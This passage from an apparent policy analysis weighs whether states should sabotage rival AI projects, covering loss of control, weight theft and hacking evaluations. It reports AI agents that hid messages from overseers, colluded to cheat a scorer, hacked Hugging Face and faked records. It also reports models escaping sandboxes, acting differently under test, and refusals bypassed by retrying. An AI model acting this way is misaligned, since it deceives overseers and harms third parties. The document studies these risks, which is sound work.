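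The objection applies to fears of both misuse and loss of control, but probably more strongly to loss of control. Outsiders can get some idea from a large data centre of how powerful the systems inside might be, but they can learn little from it about whether the developer supervises them properly. The recursion red line partly avoids this problem, because handing all AI research to AI systems is risky even for a careful developer.

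Abecassis proposes keeping deterrence but drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor. The aim would then be to prevent advanced AI development altogether, and the world would wait longer for some of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines, and think the inspections and other transparency measures they recommend could help states enforce them.

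### Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

According to the RAND critics, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. Abecassis points out that developers track a training run closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis observed about a race to superintelligence, people playing the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides down, but Abecassis had not seen even physical attacks halt AI development. War games are weak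 evidence about real wars, because somebody has to decide what each attack achieves, but these exercises do suggest that informed people find mutual sabotage a natural move.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more fragile than this. The leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to protect itself against all of this would fall behind.

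The two sides are partly talking about different periods. The reader who defended MAIM accepted that unreliable attacks would eventually become a problem, but saw little sign of it in 2025, when there were few frontier data centres and security was terrible. The critics' case gets stronger if training spreads across many sites. It would also get stronger if developers learned to use AI to block cyberattacks reliably, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think is possible. A state that wanted to stop a project would then have to consider physical attacks, which carry a greater risk of war.

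Even if the critics are right that sabotage can only delay a project, a delay could still be very valuable to a state that fears domination. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. An attack that delayed American labs by six months and left Chinese labs untouched would have erased that lead. A state that fears loss of control gains less, because the attack only postpones the dangerous system. The delay helps if somebody uses the time to make the system safer, but if the developer skips safety tests to make up for lost time, the attack may make matters worse. The critics' objection therefore weakens the loss-of-control argument for sabotage more than the domination argument, although MAIM's supporters usually hope that the delay would lead to negotiations.

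### Whether a state would dare, and whether its rival would listen

Sabotage could also provoke the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney cite America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that a conventional missile strike on the United States would be especially dangerous, because the Americans may be unable to rule out a nuclear warhead on any of China's long-range missiles.

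Another obstacle is psychological, because most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something apparently harmless, and think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they don't rule war out, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

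Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Spy agencies and cyber commands already prepare for operations against rivals' technology, and need little encouragement to add AI projects to their targets. This argument is convincing for espionage and covert sabotage, which governments carry out anyway, but much less so for missile strikes, for which political leaders would have to take public responsibility.

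Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND analysts' description of MAIM threats as unilateral and coercive. In their view, a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. This argument applies only to bids for dominance, and a government that let a private company run a careless experiment would not be making one. Its neighbours could still claim a right to protect themselves, but they would have to base it on the danger the experiment posed to them.

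The threat of sabotage might not deter a rival even if the state making it is willing to carry it out. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that the rival loses its AI project whether it halts to avoid sabotage or continues and is sabotaged. All it stands to lose by continuing is the money spent in the meantime, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Abecassis similarly concludes that the threat would probably have to include punishment beyond the loss of the project to outweigh the attraction of world dominance, and that this added punishment would make escalation more likely.

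Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer, which is to threaten only particular methods. If a state says it will sabotage an intelligence recursion but not slower work under human supervision, its rival has a reason to choose the slower work, because it can then keep its project. If the rival chooses the recursion anyway, it has to spend heavily on defending itself, and it reveals its intentions. This could reduce the danger of loss of control even if neither side stopped racing, and it may be the most useful thing MAIM could do about that danger. However, the state making the threat must be able to tell a recursion from supervised work.

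The RAND analysts' worst fear is what they call a hair-trigger balance of AI terror, in which each side studies the other's projects obsessively and may start a war over a misunderstanding. They also think a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could block the attack, which gives its rivals a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states may misjudge each other, but blame the race itself. Without MAIM, they argue, states would have the same fears and weapons, but fewer agreed ways of backing down. They may be right that some communication is better than none, but governments could set up hotlines and inspections without endorsing sabotage, so this argument supports only part of the MAIM proposal.

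### One great danger or many smaller ones

Mazarr questions the view of AI progress behind the argument about dominance, expecting superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and much sooner in some fields than in others. Even then, people will need years to test its discoveries and manufacture its inventions, so no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could quickly put one developer far ahead of its rivals, and that the heads of leading AI companies are planning on something like it. They say states can't base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

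If AI progress is as gradual as Mazarr thinks, fear of a rival's dominance is a much weaker reason for sabotage, even without theft. The argument from loss of control does not weaken in the same way, because an AI system could cause terrible harm without giving any country an advantage. Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers, including AI models that cause harm on their own and people who use them to make pathogens or attack infrastructure, and argues that mutual strikes on AI projects cannot remedy these. If such dangers come from many developers and users, destroying one data centre leaves most of them in place. A strike makes more sense if the danger comes from one reckless project that has not yet finished its system and no one else is about to build the same thing.

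## When fear of a rival's loss of control is a reason to act

A state may want to stop a reckless project purely because it fears an accident. Only the term PS in the strike condition then counts in favour of an attack, and the argument needs four premises:

1. The rival's system could escape control.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. Action would lower the total risk, including the risks that the action itself creates.
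4. The state's own project is not as dangerous as the one it wants to stop.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Events in 2026 have made an escape much more believable, but neither the United States nor China could easily show that its own project is the safe one.

### Whether a system could escape

The theoretical case for expecting an escape starts with training. Developers reward good behaviour, but as Rendall and colleagues explain, many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a model that behaves well in training may behave very differently later. Power and resources would help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction.

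A real case came in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was putting tens of thousands of these agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) through hacking exercises, and intended each to work alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, later sent investigators to OpenAI. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given impossible exercises and began looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and a day later another got its own code running on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined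 the attack.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly after information about how the scorer worked. The agents recognised the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small-scale faked records of what an agent had done. The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents had already worked out how to generate answers the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got the answers.

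Anthropic's models have caused smaller incidents. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. METR has documented 44 incidents across major developers, including some in which agents only faked their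 results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Developers also measure how often models leave a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a model can reach. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple precautions, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, was less likely to try to escape in the company's controlled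 tests.

Some of this improvement may come from models recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the good conduct would continue in real use.

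These results support a limited version of the premise. Present systems can coordinate, leave the environment their developers meant them to stay in and break into a real company, all without any hostile aim. But the break-ins happened during tests, and people were able to stop them. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. A foreign government would most want to know whether the OpenAI agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour, but METR's inquiry did not cover either question.

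The implications for superintelligence are harder to judge. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own report, but if they are right, the main source of reassurance will disappear as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

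That change could be close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from the July models' research abilities to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A much more capable system might understand its instructions better than the OpenAI agents did, or might be better at evading the people who want to stop it. The incidents make it hard to set P at zero, but a government cannot work out from them whether P is 2% or 20%.

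### Whether the harm would cross borders

Borders won't protect a country from an escaped AI system that is powerful enough. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue this in *The Manhattan Trap* from the assumptions of people who want to race, who expect artificial superintelligence to be able to overpower the armed forces of any great power. A system that could do that under its developer's control could also do it after escaping, and the developer's own country would have no better defence than its neighbours. An escaped system could also spread copies of itself through the internet. Rendall and colleagues mention Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world.

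A less capable system might do most of its damage in its developer's own country. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. A larger accident of this kind could cripple the developer's networks and leave other countries almost untouched, and a rival might quietly welcome that outcome. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control among five ways AGI could shift the balance of power between the United States and China.

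A state should therefore count in P only the accidents that would reach it. In the earlier example of the reckless rival with no lead, P = 0.10, S = 200 and f = 0.6, so an attack gains 12 and costs 10. If only one accident in five would cross the border, P falls to 0.02 and the gain falls to 2.4, which is less than the attack costs. So the premise is strongest for a project close to superintelligence and weak for most of what labs are doing now.

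### Whether action would lower the total risk

The best argument for action is that time is scarce. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project can gain a decisive advantage only through extremely fast progress, since rivals would keep up with anything slower, and that fast progress leaves hardly any time to develop methods of control. A government that delays such a project may give researchers everywhere more time to develop them.

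But an attack can make the surviving project more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman note that competition already tempts states to move resources from control research to capabilities and to choose quicker, riskier methods. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder. A country that has just lost a data centre to a foreign missile would probably hurry more, share less and refuse outsiders access to the replacement.

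The strike condition leaves this out because it assumes that a failed attack changes nothing. Suppose a failed attack raises the risk of catastrophe from P to P′. A successful attack removes the risk, so the overall risk after attacking is (1 − f)P′. With f = 0.6 and P = 0.10, this is lower than the original risk only if P′ is below 0.10/0.4, or 25%. If the rival's hurried second attempt is more dangerous than that, the attack increases the chance of the accident it was meant to prevent.

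A government may also underestimate the risk that attacking a rival's project would start a war. Katzke and Futerman think it might persuade itself that an attack with cyber or conventional weapons would stay limited. That belief would make the attack more tempting but no safer. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Because of this risk, a state could be right about the rival's recklessness and still do better to leave the project alone.

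### Whether the state's own project is any safer

Even a successful attack does little good if the attacker then builds the same kind of system. Suppose the first superintelligence determines what happens to everyone. Stopping the rival then replaces the rival's 10% risk with the risk from the state's own project, o, and the gain from acting is f(P − o)S rather than fPS. If o is 2%, the gain is 0.6 × 0.08 × 200 = 9.6, which is less than the cost of 10, so in this example the state has no reason to attack even though its project is five times safer than its rival's.

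The calculation changes if both projects would go ahead anyway and each would bring its own risk. The risk from the state's own project is then the same whether or not it attacks, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But the state could almost certainly remove that risk by halting its project, with no risk of retaliation. It would lose whatever the project might have gained it, including protection against the rival. Still, a government that considers bombing a foreign lab before it considers pausing its own probably has motives besides safety.

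The strongest argument for the premise is that some developers are more careful than others. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If everyone is free to go ahead, the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that lead time to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. By the same reasoning, slowing a careless rival might give a careful developer time to develop AI safely.

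This works only if the leader spends the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American administration would, because it has announced a policy of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. China also has to judge the American project on the public record, and the Hugging Face hack, the incidents in Anthropic's tests and the sandbox results all involve American models. That may only be because American companies disclose more, but it would still be hard to convince China that the world's safety depends on stopping Chinese labs and leaving American ones alone.

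Stopping one project may also hand the lead to another. If the best competing models are only a few months behind, destroying the leading project delays the next advance by a few months and changes who makes it. That could help a lot if the next developer is much more careful, but it makes things worse if that developer is less careful, and the attacker may have little idea which is the case.

### The charge of pretext

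A state that races to build AGI while citing safety will look as if it wants to win. In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, keep American technology from helping China's AI industry, and prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China. Each recommendation may be sensible, but a Chinese official who read them together would be unlikely to conclude that America's main worry was an accident.

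A government that wants to cripple its rival may also be right that the rival's system is about to escape. But other countries have to rely on its estimate of P, which may come from secret intelligence, and they know that it gains from exaggerating. Rendall and colleagues see a precedent in cases where groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats, and they think some of the technology industry's lobbying about China resembles this. A state that others suspect of doing the same will find it harder to recruit allies, and its rival will treat a reasonable safety demand as an attempt to hold it back.

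### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman give a reason to think that the attacker's argument probably also applies to its own project. They address Americans who want a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence before China. The case for such a race assumes that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make the race self-defeating. Rivals that understand the stakes have a reason to attack the project. If it survives, it must advance so fast that its developers may lose control. If they keep control, the few people in charge gain enough power over their own country to threaten its democracy.

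Theft does not solve the leader's problem, since rivals that can steal the system may keep pace and rivals that can't may turn to force. A state that wants to stop a foreign project for fear that it will lose control of its AI faces the same difficulty, because the faster and more decisive the state expects superintelligence to be, the less it can trust itself to control its own system.

A state might build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It regards either Chinese dominance or a Chinese loss of control as no better than its own loss of control, so it chooses a 10% chance of disaster over a 20% chance.

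The choice is much closer if, as in the earlier examples, a catastrophe is twice as bad as domination. Building then has an expected loss of 0.10 × 200 = 20. If China is equally likely to lose control, holding back has an expected loss of 0.20 × (0.10 × 200 + 0.90 × 100) = 22. A small fall in the chance that China builds it, from 20% to 18%, would make holding back the better choice.

### An offer to stop both projects

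A state accused of using safety as a pretext for taking the lead can answer by offering to halt its own project if the rival halts too. It would then be asking the rival to do only what it would do itself, and neither project would gain the lead because the other had stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, so the offer need not depend on goodwill.

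Katzke and Futerman explain how this could work by describing the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. Their illustrative payoffs, read to fit this definition, are 10 for each side if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the one it leaves behind. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections and satellite monitoring could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

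The result depends heavily on how much a government would value racing alone. If it were confident of controlling its system and keeping its democracy, it might put the value at 12 instead of 2. It would then prefer to race whether or not the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Treaties can still survive in a prisoner's dilemma, but they need much stronger monitoring and penalties. A government's belief about loss of control therefore affects both its reasons for attacking a rival and its reasons for stopping its own work.

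An offer of a joint halt is better evidence that a country fears the technology when it comes from the leader, because the leader would be giving up its advantage. A follower would be giving up a project that was losing, and may hope to catch up while the leader has stopped. It could make its offer more convincing by accepting inspections first or by stopping work before the leader does.

If both sides agreed to halt and one secretly carried on, the other could act against the project with little risk of looking hypocritical. Katzke and Futerman doubt that force would often be necessary, because states that understood the danger would have little reason to cheat. That may be too optimistic. Governments sometimes break agreements because a new leader disagrees with the old one about the risk.

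### What the leaders believe

Little in American leaders' public statements suggests that they would stop their own project for fear of an accident. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and cite a *New York Times* report from September 2026 in which he said that a smart president was all it took to rein in AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style race to AGI. Both positions treat falling behind as a more urgent problem than loss of control, though neither rules out concern about the latter.

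China's official language has been more explicit about the danger. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that included the possibility of AI trying to seize control from humans. Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of unintended problems of control, though the United States did so under its previous president. Official language is weak evidence of what leaders would do in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not yet guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in May 2026 and agreed to set up further talks.

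Leaders who don't believe superintelligence is possible are unlikely to start a war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues point out that these leaders may also underestimate the danger of their own systems escaping, which makes an accident more likely. Persuading only one government that superintelligence is possible could be particularly awkward, because it would fear the other's project while the other saw no reason to stop.

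A frightening incident might persuade several governments at once. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. Trump made his remark about a smart president two months after the attack.

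## Whether theft strengthens the case for striking early

A state that expects to get a copy of its rival's model has less reason to fear the rival's lead. In the running example, that expectation cut q, the chance of a lasting lead, from 0.30 to 0.05, and an attack was no longer worthwhile. But the example kept P, the chance of a shared catastrophe, at 2% regardless of how many governments and gangs were running the model. If P rises as the model spreads, the case for attacking can become stronger than it was without theft.

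### Why more holders mean more danger

Every new holder of a dangerous model is another operator who might lose control of it or use it as a weapon. They also work without most of the developer's protections, since nobody can monitor or ban them and they can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Sometimes they don't need to undo it. When DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

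A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a stolen model can withdraw or retrain its own copy, but the thieves will go on running the flawed version, perhaps without ever hearing about the problem.

Suppose that holder i has a chance pᵢ of causing a catastrophe, and that the holders' risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the holders. Each term is the chance that one holder avoids a catastrophe, so the product is the chance that they all do. With 14 holders at 5% each, P is just over one half, even though each of the 14 could truthfully say that its own copy was very unlikely to cause a disaster.

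### Who the thieves are

Some thieves may be more reckless with a model than the people who built it, but others probably would not be.

A rival great power is the most capable thief, and the one hardest to accuse of being careless with a stolen model. Its leaders have a country to lose and a strong reason to guard their copy, which is worth less to them if everyone has one. The developers it would steal from don't set a very high standard of care themselves, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But an intelligence agency that steals a model for hacking will probably remove its refusals and connect it to real networks, which is dangerous. AISI was running Mythos 5 in much the same way when the model acted against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes. A military hacking unit might run its copy like that every day, and would be much less likely to publish a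 report when something went wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about small pariah states, which they group with terrorists as "rogue actors". This grouping may overstate the risk that a pariah state would commit deliberate mass murder. Its government has a territory and leaders who want to stay in power, so other states can threaten it with retaliation, which may not work on a cult. But a pariah government would probably be less careful than the developer in other ways. It would have fewer experts who could tell that the model was behaving strangely. It might also need money badly enough to sell copies, and each sale would add another holder of the model.

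Criminals such as ransomware gangs need victims who can pay, so they have no interest in a catastrophe, though they might cause one by releasing thousands of cheap AI agents onto other people's networks. Terrorists may want a catastrophe, and they are more dangerous the more carefully they work.

Terrorist groups are also the least able to steal a model from a leading lab. Security at RAND's SL3 would probably keep them out, though a great power could still get in. They are more likely to get a copy second-hand, through a leak, a sale or a break-in at an agency that stole the model earlier and guarded it badly. The danger from terrorists therefore depends partly on how well governments that steal a model guard their copies.

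### The example with the thieves included

Suppose that the developer's risk is 2%, as before, and that a great power, a pariah state, and a criminal or terrorist group each steal a copy. The two states each have a 5% risk, and the group has a 10% risk. The chance that all four holders avoid a catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.796, so P is 20.4%, about ten times the developer's own risk.

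The other figures in the strike condition stay the same (f = 0.6, q = 0.05, R = 100, S = 200 and C = 10). An attack that stops the project before anyone has copied the model removes the danger from all four holders, because the thieves have nothing to steal. The gain is

0.6 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.204 × 200) = 27.5

which is well above the cost of 10. It is also above the 20.4 that the state would have gained if it had expected no theft at all. Expected theft has removed most of the fear of the rival's power, but it has added even more fear of everyone else.

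The result depends heavily on who the thieves are, as the table shows by adding them one at a time.

| Expected holders | P | Gain from attacking before the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 2% | 5.4 |
| Developer and great power | 6.9% | 11.3 |
| The same, plus a pariah state | 11.6% | 16.9 |
| The same, plus a criminal or terrorist group | 20.4% | 27.5 |

If the great power is the only thief, attacking is only slightly better for the state than waiting. If the great power is also as careful as the developer, with a risk of 2% instead of 5%, the gain from attacking is only 7.8, and waiting is better.

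Once all three thieves have their copies, an attack on the developer stops only one holder out of four. (Whether the state could also destroy the other copies is a separate problem.) P falls by just 1.62 percentage points, to 18.8%, and the gain is

0.6 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.0162 × 200) = 4.9

or about half the cost. An attack that looked like a bargain the week before the theft is a waste the week after.

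Expected theft can therefore create a brief period in which striking looks best. The period begins when the project is close enough to a dangerous model for the state to take the danger seriously, and it ends as the copies spread. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a bid for AI supremacy could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes", because they fear what the leader will do with its power. Even a state without that fear has a deadline for striking if it expects the model to be stolen.

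The deadline is especially dangerous because nobody knows when it falls. If the state waits for better evidence about the model, it may learn that spies copied the weights months ago, so it has a reason to act on weaker evidence. It might strike even if it strongly suspects that the weights have already been stolen. If it thinks the chance of that is 50%, the expected gain from striking is 16.2, halfway between 27.5 and 4.9, which still exceeds the cost. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the state is about 78% sure that the thieves have copies.

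The developer in this example is the safest of the four holders. The state would be attacking it for what others might do with its work, which would be hard to justify to the developer's government or anyone else.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The formula assumes that the holders' risks are independent, which is questionable because they all run the same model. If training has given it a hidden goal, every copy has that goal. At one extreme the risks overlap completely, so whatever goes wrong for a careful holder also goes wrong for the careless ones. P is then the largest single risk, 10%, and the gain from attacking before the theft is 15. At the other extreme the catastrophes never coincide, so P is the sum of the four risks, 22%, and the gain is 29.4. The gain is positive in both cases, so the case for an early attack doesn't depend on the assumption of independence.

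The example also treats all three thefts as certain. If the criminal or terrorist group has a 25% chance of getting a copy, its contribution falls from 10% to 2.5%. P is then 13.8%, and the gain falls to 19.5.

An attack meant to stop a model from spreading may cause more copies to spread. A developer that expects to be bombed will probably keep backups in more places, perhaps abroad, and each backup gives thieves another target. Hackers who break into a lab to corrupt a model may leave behind a way in for other hackers. Angry employees might even publish the weights, which would make attacking pointless. If copies spread only when the attack fails, the attack stops being worthwhile if a failure would push P above about 42%, and four more holders as dangerous as the terrorist group would be enough to do that. A state considering an attack on a finished model should take this risk seriously,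 because a finished model is easy to copy quickly, whereas early in training there is much less worth saving.

The state considering the attack may itself be one of the thieves. In this example it almost has to be, because q fell to 0.05 on the expectation that its own spies would get the model. One of the 5% risks is then its own, and that risk can hardly justify attacking another country. If the state could guard and run its copy well enough to add no risk, the other three holders would still bring P to 16.2%, and the gain from attacking would be 22.5. If it also expected to be the only thief, the developer's 2% would be the only risk left, the gain would be 5.4, and stealing the model would be better than destroying it. An early attack would also deprive the state of the copy it hoped to steal, and that loss belongs in C.

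The outcome is worse if the state's own spies fail to steal the model and a criminal group succeeds, because the rival keeps its lead over the state and a careless group also has the model. With q back at 0.30 and P at 11.8%, the gain from attacking before the theft is 32.2, the highest figure in any of these examples. A government therefore has the most reason to strike early when it doubts that its own spies will succeed and fears that others will.

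An attack may also only postpone the spread of capable models. In the summer, open-weight models were only months behind the frontier on hacking. If anyone can soon download a model as capable as the one the thieves wanted, the attack prevents only the catastrophes that would have happened in the meantime. On the figures above, even an attack that works as planned has to prevent at least 29% of the expected loss from catastrophe to be worthwhile.

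The other doubt is about C, the harm from attacking. A value of 10 corresponds to a 5% chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe. If that chance is more than about 14%, the attack isn't worthwhile even at the best moment.

### Holders and attackers who mean well

The thieves in the example are careless or malicious, but P can rise even if every holder wants the best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of agents who could each take the same step alone, with consequences for everybody. Each agent estimates the step's value and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the agent who most overestimates the benefits decides for the whole group.

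In their model, each estimate is the true value of the step plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. With N agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance for a single agent. This is the earlier formula for P with equal risks for all holders. It gives about 50% for four agents and 58% for five.

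Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A holder of a stolen AI model might publish the weights for equally high-minded reasons, or let the model redesign itself in the hope of curing diseases sooner. Even if all the other holders thought this was madness, their objections would make little difference.

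The curse also applies to the governments that want to stop the project. If five of them can sabotage it, the most frightened one decides whether anybody does. Bostrom and colleagues treat spoiling a worthwhile initiative as the same problem in reverse. They also mention Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who at first told nobody that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was building a bomb, and this led to the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. This kind of error is more likely when governments expect a theft soon, because they have little time to compare their evidence.

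To cancel out the bias, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents become more reluctant to act alone. A government could follow it by assuming that it is the most alarmed of all the governments able to attack, and asking whether an attack would still look right. In one version of their model, two agents should each act only if they rate the step above 0.54 on the same scale, and four agents only if they rate it above 1. A simpler rule is to attack only if most of the governments able to do so would vote for it.

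The principle assumes that the agents care about the common good, so explaining the curse won't help with a state that attacks for its own advantage. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that defying the majority has turned out well many times, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply to them on this concession. The reply is somewhat convincing for whistleblowers and inventors, whose work other people can criticise and correct, but much less so for a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country.

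### What a stolen model could do now

Tests can show how much harm a model could do for someone who wanted it to, but not whether the right risk to assign to a thief is 10% or 0.1%. Test results on hacking have changed quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step break-in on which AISI later tested Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, on a small and weakly defended network.

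The network described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) was much harder. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

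AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. They are a much better guide to what a thief could do, because a thief can switch the safeguards off too.

Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security team to notice the intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords or other credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. AISI nevertheless calls the result a floor on the models' abilities and thinks they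 can probably do more.

The result supports OpenAI's decision to put both models in its "Critical" category for hacking. This category is for models that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI's test bears mainly on the second ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some idea of the model's limits on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite".

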